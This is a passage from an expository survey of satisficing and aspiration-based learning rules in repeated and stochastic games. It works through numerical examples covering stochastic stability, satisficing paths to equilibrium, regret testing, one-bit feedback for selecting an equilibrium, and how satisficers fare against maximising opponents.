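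From the low start, the result depends on how fast aspirations update. Runs that begin with mutual defection or mutual cooperation stay there. With λ = 0.8, every run that begins with one-sided defection ends in cooperation, so three in four runs overall end that way. With λ = 0.99, a single payoff of 5 raises the exploiter's aspiration only from 0.5 to 0.545. The exploitation would have to last 12 rounds to raise it above 1, and the victim almost always defects before then. About three in four runs therefore end in mutual defection, as with a fixed threshold.

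Slow updating also delays agreement when aspirations start too high. While both players' aspirations are between 3 and 5, their payoffs average about 2 per round. Aspirations that start at 4 therefore take about 70 rounds to fall to 3 with λ = 0.99, compared with three or four with λ = 0.8.

### Results that depend on the starting point

Several theorems guarantee a good outcome only if players' aspirations start high. Pazgal (1998), in *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games*, studied games in which one outcome is best for everybody. If initial aspirations are high enough, the players converge to that outcome with probability close to 1, given certain assumptions about random errors. Kim (1999), in *Satisficing and optimality in 2×2 common interest games*, reached a similar conclusion for symmetric two-player, two-action games, provided that aspirations start close to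 the efficient payoff and adjust slowly.

The Stag Hunt shows why the high starting threshold helps. In the version below, both players do best if they both choose A, but B is safer for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Row plays B | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

Players whose aspirations are between 3 and 4 reject everything except (A, A), but players who aspire to 2.5 will accept (B, B) if they find it first. Kim found that convergence in coordination games takes longer the more the efficient outcome conflicts with the safe one.

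Other models have several steady states even when the players learn from long experience. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001), two players play many times with fixed aspirations, then adjust their aspirations towards the average payoff and start again. Every steady state without randomisation is either Pareto-efficient or a "protected" Nash equilibrium, in which neither player is worse off if the other deviates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both steady states, and play can reach each from a sizeable range of initial aspirations.

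Yi (2014), in *Essays in Economic Theory*, found the same split in a model where agents also keep a running valuation of their current action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, they end up either all cooperating or all defecting, depending on past play. An agent choosing alone eventually settles on the action with the best worst case, even when another action pays more on average. Offered a sure 2 or an even chance of 0 or 10, it ends up with the sure 2, although the gamble is worth 5 on average. Sooner or later the gamble produces a run of zeros bad enough to make the agent abandon it and lower its standard, whereas the sure payoff never falls short for an agent that has learned to expect 2.

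### Rare errors and stochastic stability

Random errors can remove this dependence on the starting point. *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Ray, Karandikar and colleagues, 1998) studies two players who repeat a game with two actions each, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player switches actions only after a payoff below its aspiration, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. Aspirations follow payoffs, but occasionally a small random error, called a tremble, moves one of them up or down. The paper proves that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

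Trembles help because mutual defection is easier to upset than mutual cooperation. Suppose both players are defecting and aspire to exactly 1, and a tremble raises Row's aspiration to 1.1. Row is now slightly dissatisfied and may switch. If its chance of switching each round is 0.2 times its shortfall, that chance starts at 2% and shrinks as its aspiration returns to 1. With λ = 0.9, Row has only an 18% chance of switching before it is content again. With λ = 0.99 the chance is 87%, and with λ = 0.999 Row is almost certain to switch. Once Row cooperates, Column gets 5 and begins to aspire to more than 1. When Row goes back to defecting, both players can be dissatisfied with mutual defection, and they may switch to cooperation together.

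A tremble can also disrupt mutual cooperation. Row aspires to 3.1, tries defecting and gets 5, and Column retaliates. Both players then get 1 each but still aspire to about 3, so they keep searching. Because their aspirations adjust slowly, they have time to find mutual cooperation again before those aspirations fall to the level of mutual defection.

An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time players spend there does not vanish as trembles become ever rarer. Suppose that a tremble occurs once in 1,000 rounds, that a tremble at mutual defection leads to mutual cooperation with probability 0.4, and that a tremble at mutual cooperation leads to mutual defection with probability 0.01. An average visit then lasts 2,500 rounds at mutual defection and 100,000 at mutual cooperation, so the players cooperate in about 98% of rounds. If trembles are a thousand times rarer, both kinds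 of visit last a thousand times as long and the share stays at 98%. Both outcomes are therefore stochastically stable in this example.

The concept describes only the very long run. With one tremble per million rounds, players who start at mutual defection stay there for 2.5 million rounds on average, even though mutual cooperation makes up 98% of play in the long run. A designer who makes trembles rarer therefore also makes players slower to escape a bad start.

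### From two players to many

*Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) extended the analysis to any number of players and actions. In its rule, a dissatisfied player keeps its action with a probability that falls in proportion to its shortfall, down to a fixed minimum above 0. Otherwise, it picks one of the other actions at random. Because the probability of switching shrinks with the gap, a player can settle even if its aspiration approaches its payoff from above. Under the abrupt rule used in the two runs above, a player that aspires to 3.01 and gets 3 is as likely to redraw as one that aspires to 5.

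Chasparis and colleagues' first theorem covers every finite game. As trembles become rare, the players spend almost all their time in states where each player repeats one action and aspires to exactly the payoff it brings. In the long run, each of these states takes up a fixed share of the time, regardless of where play began. Chasparis and colleagues also repaired the earlier two-player analysis by Ray and colleagues, which wrongly assumed that the process has a smoothness property called the strong Feller property. The new proof does not need this property.

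The second theorem identifies the states that take up the time, but only in what Chasparis and colleagues call strict coordination games. These games have a set of desirable profiles, each of which gives every player more than any profile outside the set. They also meet two conditions on the other profiles:

- If the profile is not a Nash equilibrium, some player can gain by changing its action without making anyone else worse off.
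- If it is a Nash equilibrium, the players can abandon it one after another in such a way that each departure leaves everyone who has moved, and the next player to move, worse off than at the equilibrium. Dissatisfaction can thus spread from one player to all of them.

The theorem also requires either that players' payoffs within any profile differ by less than the gap between desirable and other profiles, or that the desirable profiles are exactly those that give every player its highest payoff in the game. If either holds and trembles are small enough, the share of time players spend outside the desirable set goes to zero as updating slows.

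The Stag Hunt qualifies, with (A, A) as the only desirable profile. If both players aspire to 4 and one tries B, that player gets 2 and the other gets 0, so both start searching. With λ = 0.999, an aspiration of 4 falls by at most 0.004 per round, so the players have at least 250 rounds to find (A, A) again before (B, B) could satisfy either of them. From (B, B), a single tremble can also set both players searching, because a player who switches to A gets 0 and cuts the other's payoff from 3 to 2.

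Each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets its highest payoff by exploiting the other, so no profile is best for both and the game is not a strict coordination game. The theorem for many players therefore does not extend Ray and colleagues' result on cooperation to larger social dilemmas.

Chasparis and colleagues simulated six nodes building a communication network. Each node could create links from either or both of its neighbours. Its payoff was 1 for every other node with a path to it, minus ⅛ for each link it created. In the best network, each node creates one link, the links form a ring, and every node's payoff is 5 − ⅛ = 4.875. With λ = 0.999 and a tremble probability of 0.001, the nodes' aspirations settled near 4.875 and the share of time spent in the ring approached 1. This game is not strict, so the theorem does not cover it, but the simulation suggests that the result holds more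 widely.

When players disagree about which desirable profile is best, settling on one of them permanently could be unfair. For example, two transmitters may share a channel that only the more powerful signal gets through. Chasparis and colleagues showed that if the game treats all players alike, trembles move play among the desirable profiles so that each player gets the better position equally often in the long run.

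### An experiment with a larger social dilemma

In 2003, Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, tested an aspiration rule in a game that extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to more players and actions. Each of N agents has M units of a resource and decides how many to contribute to a group goal, keeping the rest for itself. If agent i contributes uᵢ units, its payoff is

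Rᵢ = [(u₁ + … + u_N)/N − k·uᵢ] / [M(1 − k)],

where k is between 1/N and 1. Everyone gets 1 if all contribute everything, and everyone gets 0 if nobody contributes. But each agent always does better by contributing less, so zero contributions are the only Nash equilibrium. With two agents, one unit each and k = 0.6, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 1.25 and a lone cooperator −0.25.

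The agents used the weighted average above, and a dissatisfied agent picked a new contribution uniformly at random from the possible amounts. They did not know the payoff formula or see one another's contributions. In the two-agent tests, k was 0.6, λ was 0.95 or 0.99, and initial aspirations were between 1.5 and 2, well above what full cooperation pays. Stimpson and Goodrich ran 500 games for each setting and reported the average payoff, which in this game equals the fraction of all resources that the agents contribute. This average was very high when M was small and declined gradually as M rose to 20. The agents rarely settled on bad outcomes, but with more options they more often settled on contributions slightly below the maximum.

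More agents caused a larger decline in the average payoff. With λ = 0.99 and k drawn at random, the payoff started high for two agents, but by ten agents it was approaching 0.5 for moderate values of M, which is the average for agents who contribute at random. When ten agents with one unit each are all searching, they all cooperate in only one round in 1,024 on average. Meanwhile, their aspirations sink towards the average payoff from random play, and they begin to accept mediocre outcomes.

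Stimpson and Goodrich compared the rule with two other kinds of learner, each playing against copies of itself:

- Q-learning agents estimate the long-term value of each action from the rewards that follow it and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Groups of two, three and ten, with one unit each, played 200 games of 10,000 rounds. They always converged, mostly to zero contributions and only occasionally to full cooperation.
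- Belief-based agents predict the others' contributions from past play and favour actions with a high expected payoff. In this game, contributing one more unit costs the same whatever the others do, so the predictions make no difference. With five agents, three units each and k = 0.6, the average payoff was 0.5 for agents that ignored payoffs altogether, 0.36 for moderately sensitive ones and 0.012 for highly sensitive ones.

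Stimpson and Goodrich argued in a companion paper, *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?*, that WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), a more advanced form of Q-learning, would also fail to cooperate with itself because it is designed to converge to the Nash equilibrium.

The comparison favours the satisficers in one respect, because in the tests with more than two agents their aspirations started between one and two times the highest payoff in the game. Choosing a value in that range requires knowing roughly how large payoffs can be. A designer without this knowledge could choose an enormous starting value, but the search would take longer. The high start prevents the agents from settling on zero contributions, because the average payoff is never negative and so an average aspiration that starts above 0 never falls to 0.

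Stimpson and Goodrich proved that, with a suitable λ, a group of satisficers that start with high and similar aspirations will probably reach full cooperation. They also gave a bound for a lone satisficer among agents that never contribute. Its best action is then to contribute nothing, which pays 0, while contributing pays less than 0. As its aspiration falls below 0, there is a period during which only a zero contribution satisfies it. If it fails to draw zero in that period, its aspiration may sink so low that it accepts being exploited. The period lasts at least T rounds, where

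T = log_λ[(M − 1)/M] − 1,

and the agent learns to contribute nothing with probability at least 1 − [M/(M + 1)]ᵀ. For M = 10, this guarantees a probability of only 10% with λ = 0.95, 60% with λ = 0.99 and more than 99.99% with λ = 0.999. The time the agent needs to converge grows in proportion to about 1/(1 − λ), so moving from 0.99 to 0.999 makes learning about ten times slower.

### Benchmarks and moods

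An aspiration need not be an average. In trial-and-error learning, each agent remembers a benchmark action and the payoff it last brought, and this benchmark payoff serves as the aspiration. It jumps to a new value when the agent accepts a new result. Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, describe the agent's behaviour in terms of four moods:

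- A content agent plays its benchmark action, but occasionally experiments with another. If the experiment pays more than the benchmark, the agent may adopt it.
- If a content agent's payoff rises or falls when it has not experimented, it becomes hopeful or watchful and plays the same action again.
- A hopeful agent whose payoff is still higher in the next round accepts it as the new benchmark. A watchful agent whose payoff is still lower becomes discontent. If the payoff has returned to the benchmark, either agent becomes content again.
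- A discontent agent tries actions at random. It is more likely to settle on one the more that action pays.

As experiments become rare, the agents spend nearly all their time at the Nash equilibria with the highest total payoff. If the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, they favour profiles that combine a high total payoff with little incentive to deviate.

The hopeful and watchful moods favour Nash equilibria. An agent that experiments alone at a Nash equilibrium gains nothing and returns to its benchmark, and the others wait long enough to see their payoffs return to normal. At least two agents must therefore experiment to upset the equilibrium, whereas one successful experiment can upset any other profile. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents defect nearly all the time.

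A closely related rule, optimal distributed learning, has the opposite result because it leaves out these two moods, so agents react to a changed payoff without waiting a round. If one agent experiments with cooperation during mutual defection, the other gets 5 and can immediately take it as its new benchmark. When its payoff returns to 1, it becomes discontent and starts searching. A single experiment can therefore upset a Nash equilibrium as easily as any other profile. Only profiles with high payoffs keep an advantage, because discontent agents accept them more readily. As a result, the agents spend nearly all their time at the profile with the highest total payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual cooperation.

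Both rules require the game to be interdependent, meaning that any group of agents can always affect the payoff of at least one agent outside it. Otherwise an agent could be content with an action that harms the others, who would have no way to make it switch. A clipping action can cause the same problem under the stay-or-resample rule.

Taupin and colleagues changed trial-and-error learning so that an agent does not experiment while it has the highest possible payoff. If some profile gives everyone that payoff, the agents reach such a profile with probability 1 and stay there. In the three-action game where the stay-or-resample rule fails, with payoffs of 1 for satisfied players and 0 for others, they would end up at (3, 3). They can get there because a discontent agent sometimes keeps searching even after a payoff of 1, so both players can search and draw 3 at the same time. But the agents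 must know the highest possible payoff in advance, which brings back part of the problem that learning the aspiration was meant to solve.

### Noisy payoffs

Noise is a particular problem when a player's aspiration follows the average payoff. When two players cooperate for a long time, their aspirations settle near 3. Under the abrupt rule, small errors then keep breaking up cooperation, as they do with a fixed threshold of 3. A designer who knew the game could avoid this by fixing the threshold at 2, but an adaptive aspiration that started at 2 would rise towards 3 as the players cooperated.

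Rules that switch in proportion to the shortfall react less to small errors, but they still react. Taupin and colleagues instead adapted their trial-and-error rule to what they call random games, in which each profile's payoffs are random variables. (These are not the randomly drawn games that Pradelski and Tarbush studied, where the payoffs stay fixed once drawn.) Their agents differ from those in the noiseless version in three ways:

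1. They hold each action for a block of rounds and use the average payoff over the block.
2. They sort these averages into bins of equal width. Bins 0.05 wide, for example, would put 0.61 and 0.64 together.
3. They ignore a change unless it takes them at least two bins away from the benchmark.

With suitable block lengths and bins, the agents favour roughly the same outcomes as they would without noise, but they cannot distinguish between profiles whose total payoffs are very close. Narrower bins reduce this problem but require longer blocks. Blocks must also be longer when experiments are rarer. All the agents have to start and end their blocks together, because an agent that changed its action partway through a block would distort the others' averages.

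*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* describes a rule that does not need synchronised blocks. Each agent keeps a probability for every action. After each round, it raises the probability of the action it just played by an amount proportional to the payoff, or by less if the payoff is below its aspiration. For example, suppose an agent with a step size of 0.01 plays an action that has probability 0.5 and gets 3. If it aspired to 3 or less, the probability rises to 0.515. If it aspired to 4, and each unit of shortfall cancels one unit of payoff, the probability rises only to 0.51. A single bad payoff reading therefore changes the agent's behaviour very little.

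The aspiration must change more slowly than the probabilities, so that an agent keeps comparing new actions with its earlier payoffs long enough to try alternatives. The main theorem holds for any number of players and actions if all payoffs are positive and the noise is small and bounded. As random errors become rare, the agents spend almost all their time in states in which they play a particular action profile with near certainty and each agent's aspiration is close to its payoff from that profile. These profiles need not be efficient or even Nash equilibria. The companion paper's guarantee of Nash equilibria applies only to weakly acyclic games.

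## Learning rules that stop at a best or near-best response

Players who learn by aspiration can end up repeating an action that is neither efficient nor a best response. Another line of research rules this out by defining a player as satisfied only when its strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, or within epsilon of one. Play can therefore stop only at a Nash equilibrium or an epsilon-equilibrium, where maximisers would also stop. These players are satisficers only in how they search, since an unsatisfied player may try any strategy, whereas a maximiser would switch straight to a best response.

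In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this standard leads to mutual defection, because a player that draws "defect" never changes again. If unsatisfied players toss a coin to choose an action, both defect after fewer than two further rounds on average. With a fixed payoff threshold of 3, the same players end up cooperating.

### Satisficing paths

A satisficing path is a sequence of strategy profiles in which only unsatisfied players, those who are not best responding, change strategy. Strategies may now be mixed, and an unsatisfied player may keep its strategy or switch to one that makes it worse off.

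In matching pennies, unsatisfied players who always switch to a best response never reach the game's only equilibrium, in which both show heads with probability ½. Suppose Row wins 1 from Column when the coins match and loses 1 when they differ, and both start by showing heads. Column is losing and switches to tails. Row then switches to tails, Column goes back to heads, and Row follows. Both are now showing heads again, so the cycle repeats forever.

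Column can break the cycle by showing heads with probability 0.4 instead of switching entirely to tails. Row's best response is now tails, so Row becomes unsatisfied. Column is still unsatisfied, because it wins 0.2 per round on average and could win 1 by always showing tails. Since neither player is best responding, both may change to any strategy, and the path can go straight to the equilibrium.

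### Why every finite game has a path to equilibrium

Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024), in *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, proved that every finite game has a satisficing path from any starting profile to a Nash equilibrium. Earlier proofs covered only games with two players and games that treat all players alike. The new proof extends Column's trick to any number of players:

1. Change the strategies of the unsatisfied players so that all of them stay unsatisfied and at least one satisfied player becomes unsatisfied too. Repeat this for as long as possible.
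2. If nobody is satisfied any more, everyone is free to move. Move them all to a Nash equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem.
3. If some players are still satisfied, keep their strategies fixed. The others then face a smaller game among themselves, which also has a Nash equilibrium. Move them there.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a simple example of step 3. Suppose Row defects and Column cooperates. Defecting is Row's best response whatever Column does, so Row keeps defecting. Column switches to its own best response, and both defect.

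In general, step 3 needs a further argument, because the players who stayed put might no longer be best responding once the others have moved. Suppose the movers can get as close as they like to their new strategies while all of them remain unsatisfied. At every such profile, the players who stayed put are still best responding, since otherwise step 1 could have continued. A player's possible gain from switching varies continuously with everyone's probabilities, so for the players who stayed put it is still zero when the movers reach their new strategies.

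The movers can get that close because expected payoffs are polynomials in the players' probabilities. Near the current profile there is one in which every mover is still unsatisfied and gives each of its actions positive probability. A straight line runs from that profile to the destination, and at every point before the destination the movers still give every action positive probability. A player who does so is best responding only if all its actions pay equally well. The difference in payoff between two actions is a polynomial in the position along the line. For each mover, at least one of these differences is nonzero at the start, so it has only finitely many zeros. Each mover is therefore satisfied at only finitely many points before the destination, which leaves points arbitrarily close to it where all of them are unsatisfied.

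Each round of step 1 adds at least one unsatisfied player, so a game with n players needs at most n moves, or n + 1 profiles counting the first. Yongacoglu and colleagues state the bound as n profiles, which is one too few because the path in matching pennies, a two-player game, has three.

### When players cannot randomise

Some games have suitable paths even in pure strategies. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe one such class, generalized weakly acyclic games, in which a pure satisficing path leads from every profile to a pure Nash equilibrium.

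| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Players who make only improving moves can cycle forever among the four profiles at the bottom right. At Middle-Centre, for instance, Column gets 1 and could get 2 by switching to Right, which keeps the cycle going. If Column tries Left instead, both players drop to 0, but Row's best response is then Top. If Row switches to Top while Column stays at Left, both get 9. If unsatisfied players choose each of their three actions with equal probability, they take 24 rounds on average to get from the cycle to Top-Left.

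With two players, it is enough for a pure equilibrium to be strict for one of them. With three, even an equilibrium that is strict for everyone is not enough, as Hart and Mas-Colell's three-player game showed. In another such game, from Yongacoglu and colleagues, player 1 chooses Top, Middle or Bottom, player 2 chooses Left, Centre or Right, and player 3 chooses X, Y or Z. The 27 profiles are of three kinds:

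- At (Bottom, Left, X), the only pure equilibrium, everyone gets 9.
- At 12 profiles, two players get 1 and are best responding, while the third gets 0 and is not.
- At the other 14, everyone gets 0 and nobody is best responding.

At each of the 12 profiles, the unsatisfied player can get 1 only by switching to an action that reduces exactly one other player's payoff to 0. Its other alternative leaves everyone's payoff unchanged. Exactly one player is therefore unsatisfied at any time, and play never leaves the 12 profiles. If the players start at random and unsatisfied players draw uniformly, they reach the equilibrium with probability 1/13. Otherwise, they share 2 units per round forever, when they could have shared 27.

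Randomising lets the players reach the equilibrium. At (Middle, Centre, X), player 3 gets 0 and could get 1 by switching to Y. If it instead plays Y with probability ¾ and X with probability ¼, player 2 expects ¼ from Centre and could expect ¾ from Right, so players 2 and 3 are both unsatisfied. If player 2 then switches to Left and player 3 goes back to X, all three players get 0 and are unsatisfied. Player 1 can then switch to Bottom, which brings all three to the equilibrium. The path takes three moves, and the first two each add one player to the unsatisfied group, as in step 1 of the proof.

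### From a path to a learning rule

The proof relies on an analyst who knows the whole game and moves the players along the path. The last move may require the analyst to compute a Nash equilibrium, which Yongacoglu and colleagues acknowledge is prohibitively hard in general. The theorem doesn't contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility results for uncoupled rules, because each player's moves along the path depend on the other players' payoffs.

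Random search finds a path if one exists when players draw from finitely many pure strategies, but it may not when they draw from mixed strategies, because these form a continuum. In matching pennies, for example, a player who draws its probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1 has no chance of drawing exactly ½, so random search never reaches the equilibrium.

Learners can avoid this problem by accepting near-best responses. With an epsilon of 0.1 in matching pennies, about one joint draw in 100 gives an epsilon-equilibrium. Tolerance also helps players who must estimate their payoffs, since an estimate is never exact.

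But tolerance makes paths harder to construct. A player within epsilon of a best response has to keep its strategy, so fewer players are free to change theirs. The polynomial argument also fails, because a player who uses all its actions can be within epsilon of the best payoff without being indifferent between those actions. However, the path may end at more profiles.

In 2024, Yongacoglu and colleagues left open whether paths always exist for small positive values of epsilon, and whether they always exist in stochastic games (or Markov games) with three or more players. In a stochastic game, the players' actions determine both their immediate rewards and the probabilities of the next state, and each player tries to maximise the discounted total of its rewards. A player's policy gives its probabilities of choosing each action in every state. The 2024 proof doesn't carry over directly because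 these totals depend on the players' policies in a more complicated way than one-shot payoffs depend on action probabilities.

Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, proved that paths to an epsilon-equilibrium exist in all two-player stochastic games and in symmetric stochastic games with any number of players. The paper on generalized weakly acyclic games, in a revision that cites work from 2026, lists the same two cases and describes whether such paths exist in general as an open question. For pure strategies in a one-shot game, the epsilon-best responses are the same as the best responses when epsilon is small enough, because every other action falls short by at least some fixed amount.

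In the two-player proof, suppose only one player is unsatisfied. If that player can make the other unsatisfied while remaining unsatisfied itself, both can then switch to an equilibrium. If it can't, it gradually shifts its policy towards a best response and stops as soon as it is within epsilon of one. The other player is satisfied throughout the shift and, by continuity, at the end.

In a symmetric game, players can copy one another's policies, and any two players with the same policy get the same expected total, so they are either both satisfied or both unsatisfied. Suppose a group of players shares a policy. If they are satisfied and a player outside the group isn't, that player copies them. If they are unsatisfied, they all copy an outsider. The group grows at every step until either everyone is satisfied or all the players share an unsatisfying policy, in which case they can all move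 to an equilibrium. Copying creates no new policies, so the argument also works when players choose from a finite list of policies, as long as they all have the same list and it contains an epsilon-equilibrium.

### Regret testing

Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced regret testing in 2006 for players who know neither the game nor whether they have an opponent. Each player keeps a strategy for a long stretch of rounds and tests whether its payoff came within epsilon of the best it could have got. If so, it keeps the strategy for the next stretch. Otherwise, it draws a new one at random.

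Suppose that in matching pennies Row shows heads 80% of the time and Column 30%. Row loses 0.24 per round on average, but by occasionally testing each side of the coin, it finds that always playing tails would win 0.4, so its regret is 0.64. Column wins 0.24 and could win 0.6 with tails, so its regret is 0.36. Both regrets exceed an epsilon of 0.1, so both players draw new strategies.

A player can calculate its regret from its own actions and payoffs, without seeing what the other player does. But it needs more than the one-bit signal that the stay-or-resample rule uses, because it must also estimate the payoffs its other actions would have given.

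According to Yongacoglu and colleagues, Foster and Young's convergence guarantee holds for all finite two-player games. Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi later extended the approach to "generic" games with any number of players, a class that leaves out some finite games.

### Learning in stochastic games

Agents in a stochastic game have a harder estimation problem, because an action can pay off many rounds later. If all agents learn at once, each one's environment also keeps changing. The 2021 algorithm therefore divides time into long exploration phases, during which every agent keeps its policy fixed so that the others face a stable environment. Each agent sees the current state and its own rewards, but not the other agents' actions. It estimates the value of its current policy and uses Q-learning to estimate the value of the best alternative. At the end of the phase, it keeps its policy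 if the two values differ by no more than epsilon plus a small allowance for error. Otherwise it changes its policy, with some chance of picking the new one at random from a finite list.

Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that, for any probability below 1, agents in a symmetric game will be at an epsilon-equilibrium with at least that probability in every sufficiently late phase, provided the phases are long enough. They require every policy on the list to give each action a positive probability, so that agents keep gathering information about all their actions. The theorem gives no practical estimate of how many phases the agents need.

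They tested the algorithm on a two-agent game with two states. In one state, the agents play a coordination game, and they stay there with probability 0.8 if they choose the same action and 0.2 otherwise. In the other state, they play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they return to the coordination game with probability 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.25 otherwise. Each agent had about 10,000 policies, which makes about 100 million pairs. An unsatisfied agent mostly took a small step towards its best response, so the search was not purely random.

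Each of the 250 trials had 50 phases of 50,000 rounds.

| Phase | 1 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials at an epsilon-equilibrium | 5.6% | 35.6% | 72.8% | 86% | 91.2% |

After 2.5 million rounds, about one trial in 11 was still not at an epsilon-equilibrium. The standard was also fairly loose, since epsilon was 2 and, with a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 in every round is worth only 5 in total. Yongacoglu and colleagues found that an agent within epsilon of its best response got more than 80% of its best possible return from one state and more than 85% from the other. The table's percentages also don't distinguish equilibria in which the agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma from those in which they defect.

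A similar algorithm in the paper on generalized weakly acyclic games uses pure policies and doesn't require symmetry. It works in any stochastic game where pure satisficing paths lead from every joint policy to an equilibrium and the agents can get from any state to any other. If the phases lengthen quickly enough, the agents settle on an equilibrium with probability 1. The simulation started a run from each of a game's 81 joint policies, one of which was an equilibrium. Each run had 300 phases of 30,000 rounds, and the share of runs at the equilibrium increased in later phases.

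Both algorithms assume that all agents start and end their phases together. Yongacoglu and colleagues reported in 2021 that perfect timing seemed unnecessary in practice, but they had no proof.

### Choosing an equilibrium with one bit per agent

A learner that stops at the first equilibrium it finds may stop at a poor one. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, designed agents that look for the epsilon-equilibrium with the highest social welfare, measured, for example, by total payoff. Each agent i has its own tolerance, εᵢ.

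The agents again work in phases. In each exploration phase, every agent draws a pure policy at random, plays it with occasional experiments, and estimates its value and that of its best response. It then broadcasts one bit, "content" or "discontent". An agent whose policy falls short of a best response by more than εᵢ always signals discontent. Otherwise, if the aim is the highest total payoff, it signals content with probability

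ξ^(Cᵢ − Uᵢ),

where Uᵢ is its payoff, Cᵢ is a number at least as high as any payoff it could get, and ξ is between 0 and 1. The better the agent is doing, the more likely it is to signal content.

The agents randomise independently, so the probability that all of them signal content is the product of these terms, and this product depends only on their total payoff. For each of its policies, an agent counts how often everyone was content while it was using that policy. After exploring, it commits to the policy with the highest count. The agents never tell one another their payoffs or policies.

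In the Stag Hunt, for example, (A, A) gives each agent a payoff of 4 and (B, B) gives each a payoff of 3, and both are equilibria. Let ξ be ½ and Cᵢ be 4. At (A, A), both agents always signal content. At (B, B), each signals content with probability ½, so both do with probability ¼. The agents draw the two profiles equally often, so they both signal content about four times as often at (A, A) as at (B, B), and both commit to A.

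During exploration, even a satisfied agent draws a new policy in the next phase, so the agents can't get trapped as they do under rules that keep satisfied players in place. In the three-player game with 12 trapped profiles, they would try the equilibrium in one phase out of 27 on average. With tolerances below 1, the equilibrium is the only profile that all three can endorse.

Unequal tolerances can produce an unequal result. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Row tolerates no loss and Column tolerates a loss of up to 1.5. Two profiles qualify: mutual defection, with a total payoff of 2, and Row defecting while Column cooperates, with a total of 5. The agents choose the second, which has the higher total, so Row gets 5 and Column gets 0. If both tolerate losses of more than 2, they choose mutual cooperation, which has a total of 6. A designer can also use other measures of welfare,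 such as the product of the payoffs when all are positive, which favours more equal outcomes.

Kiremitci and colleagues measure performance by the group's regret, the welfare it loses over T rounds compared with always playing the best equilibrium. They prove that expected regret is at most

C₁ + C₂ log T + C₃εT,

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants and ε is here the rate at which agents experiment within a phase. They describe this as logarithmic regret, but the last term grows in proportion to time. If all three constants were 1 and agents experimented 1% of the time, the bound for a million rounds would be about 10,015, of which the last term would contribute 10,000.

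The last term arises because agents choose the best equilibrium under experimentation, which may not be the best one without it. If there are no ties or borderline cases, a low enough rate of experimentation makes these the same equilibrium, and the loss that this term accounts for disappears. But agents that experiment less need longer phases to estimate the value of their alternatives.

The theorem also assumes that the best equilibrium is unique and that phases are long enough for accurate estimates. The number of policies is a bigger practical limitation. An agent with three actions and ten states has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pure policies, so two such agents have about 3.5 billion pairs of policies. With everything else fixed, the number of exploration phases in the guarantee grows at least as fast as the square of the number of pairs.

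## Satisficers against maximisers, people and other AI agents

Most of the results so far assume that all players follow the same rule, but a satisficer may face players that don't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest test is an opponent that always defects.

Suppose the satisficer has a fixed threshold of 3 and, when unsatisfied, cooperates or defects with equal probability. Against a defector it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it never reaches 3, keeps choosing at random and averages 0.5. The defector gets 5 in half of the rounds and 1 in the other half, so it averages 3 by exploiting the satisficer, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation.

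A maximiser that knows the satisficer's rule can do slightly better. It can wait until both are cooperating, defect for a payoff of 5, and then keep defecting for an average of 3. No strategy averages more than 3 in the long run, so the maximiser gains only the 2 extra points from its first defection, while the satisficer's average falls permanently from 3 to 0.5.

Exploitation yields more when the temptation payoff, T, which a player gets for defecting against a cooperator, is higher. A constant defector averages (T + 1)/2, which is more than 3 when T is above 5. With T = 5.8, for example, it averages 3.4.

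A satisficer with a threshold of 1 is safer. It keeps drawing actions until it defects, and both players then get 1 per round. A satisficer with an adaptive aspiration reaches the same result more slowly. An aspiration that starts at 4 takes about nine rounds to fall to 1 when λ is 0.8 and about 190 when λ is 0.99, and the defector averages 3 per round in the meantime. Slow updating therefore prolongs the exploitation of satisficers, although it helps them cooperate with one another.

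### Punishment and secure fallbacks

The satisficer is easy to exploit because it responds to a bad payoff at random, and half the time it gives the defector another 5. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, so it always answers defection with defection. Against it, a constant defector gets T once and 1 in every later round. Alternating between defecting and cooperating averages T/2, or 2.9 when T is 5.8, so a patient maximiser does best to cooperate.

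A satisficer could instead fall back on its maximin action, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff, whenever its results are poor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this action is defection, which guarantees a payoff of 1. Defecting also punishes an opponent that defects, because it cuts the opponent's average payoff from 3 to 1.

In other games, a secure fallback can reward the exploiter. In Chicken, each player can give way or stand firm. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) uses a version in which each player gets 0.84 if both give way and nothing if both stand firm. If only one gives way, that player gets 0.33 and the other gets 1. Giving way is the maximin action because it guarantees 0.33, but it gives an opponent that stands firm the highest payoff in the game. To punish that opponent, the player would have to stand firm too and risk getting nothing.

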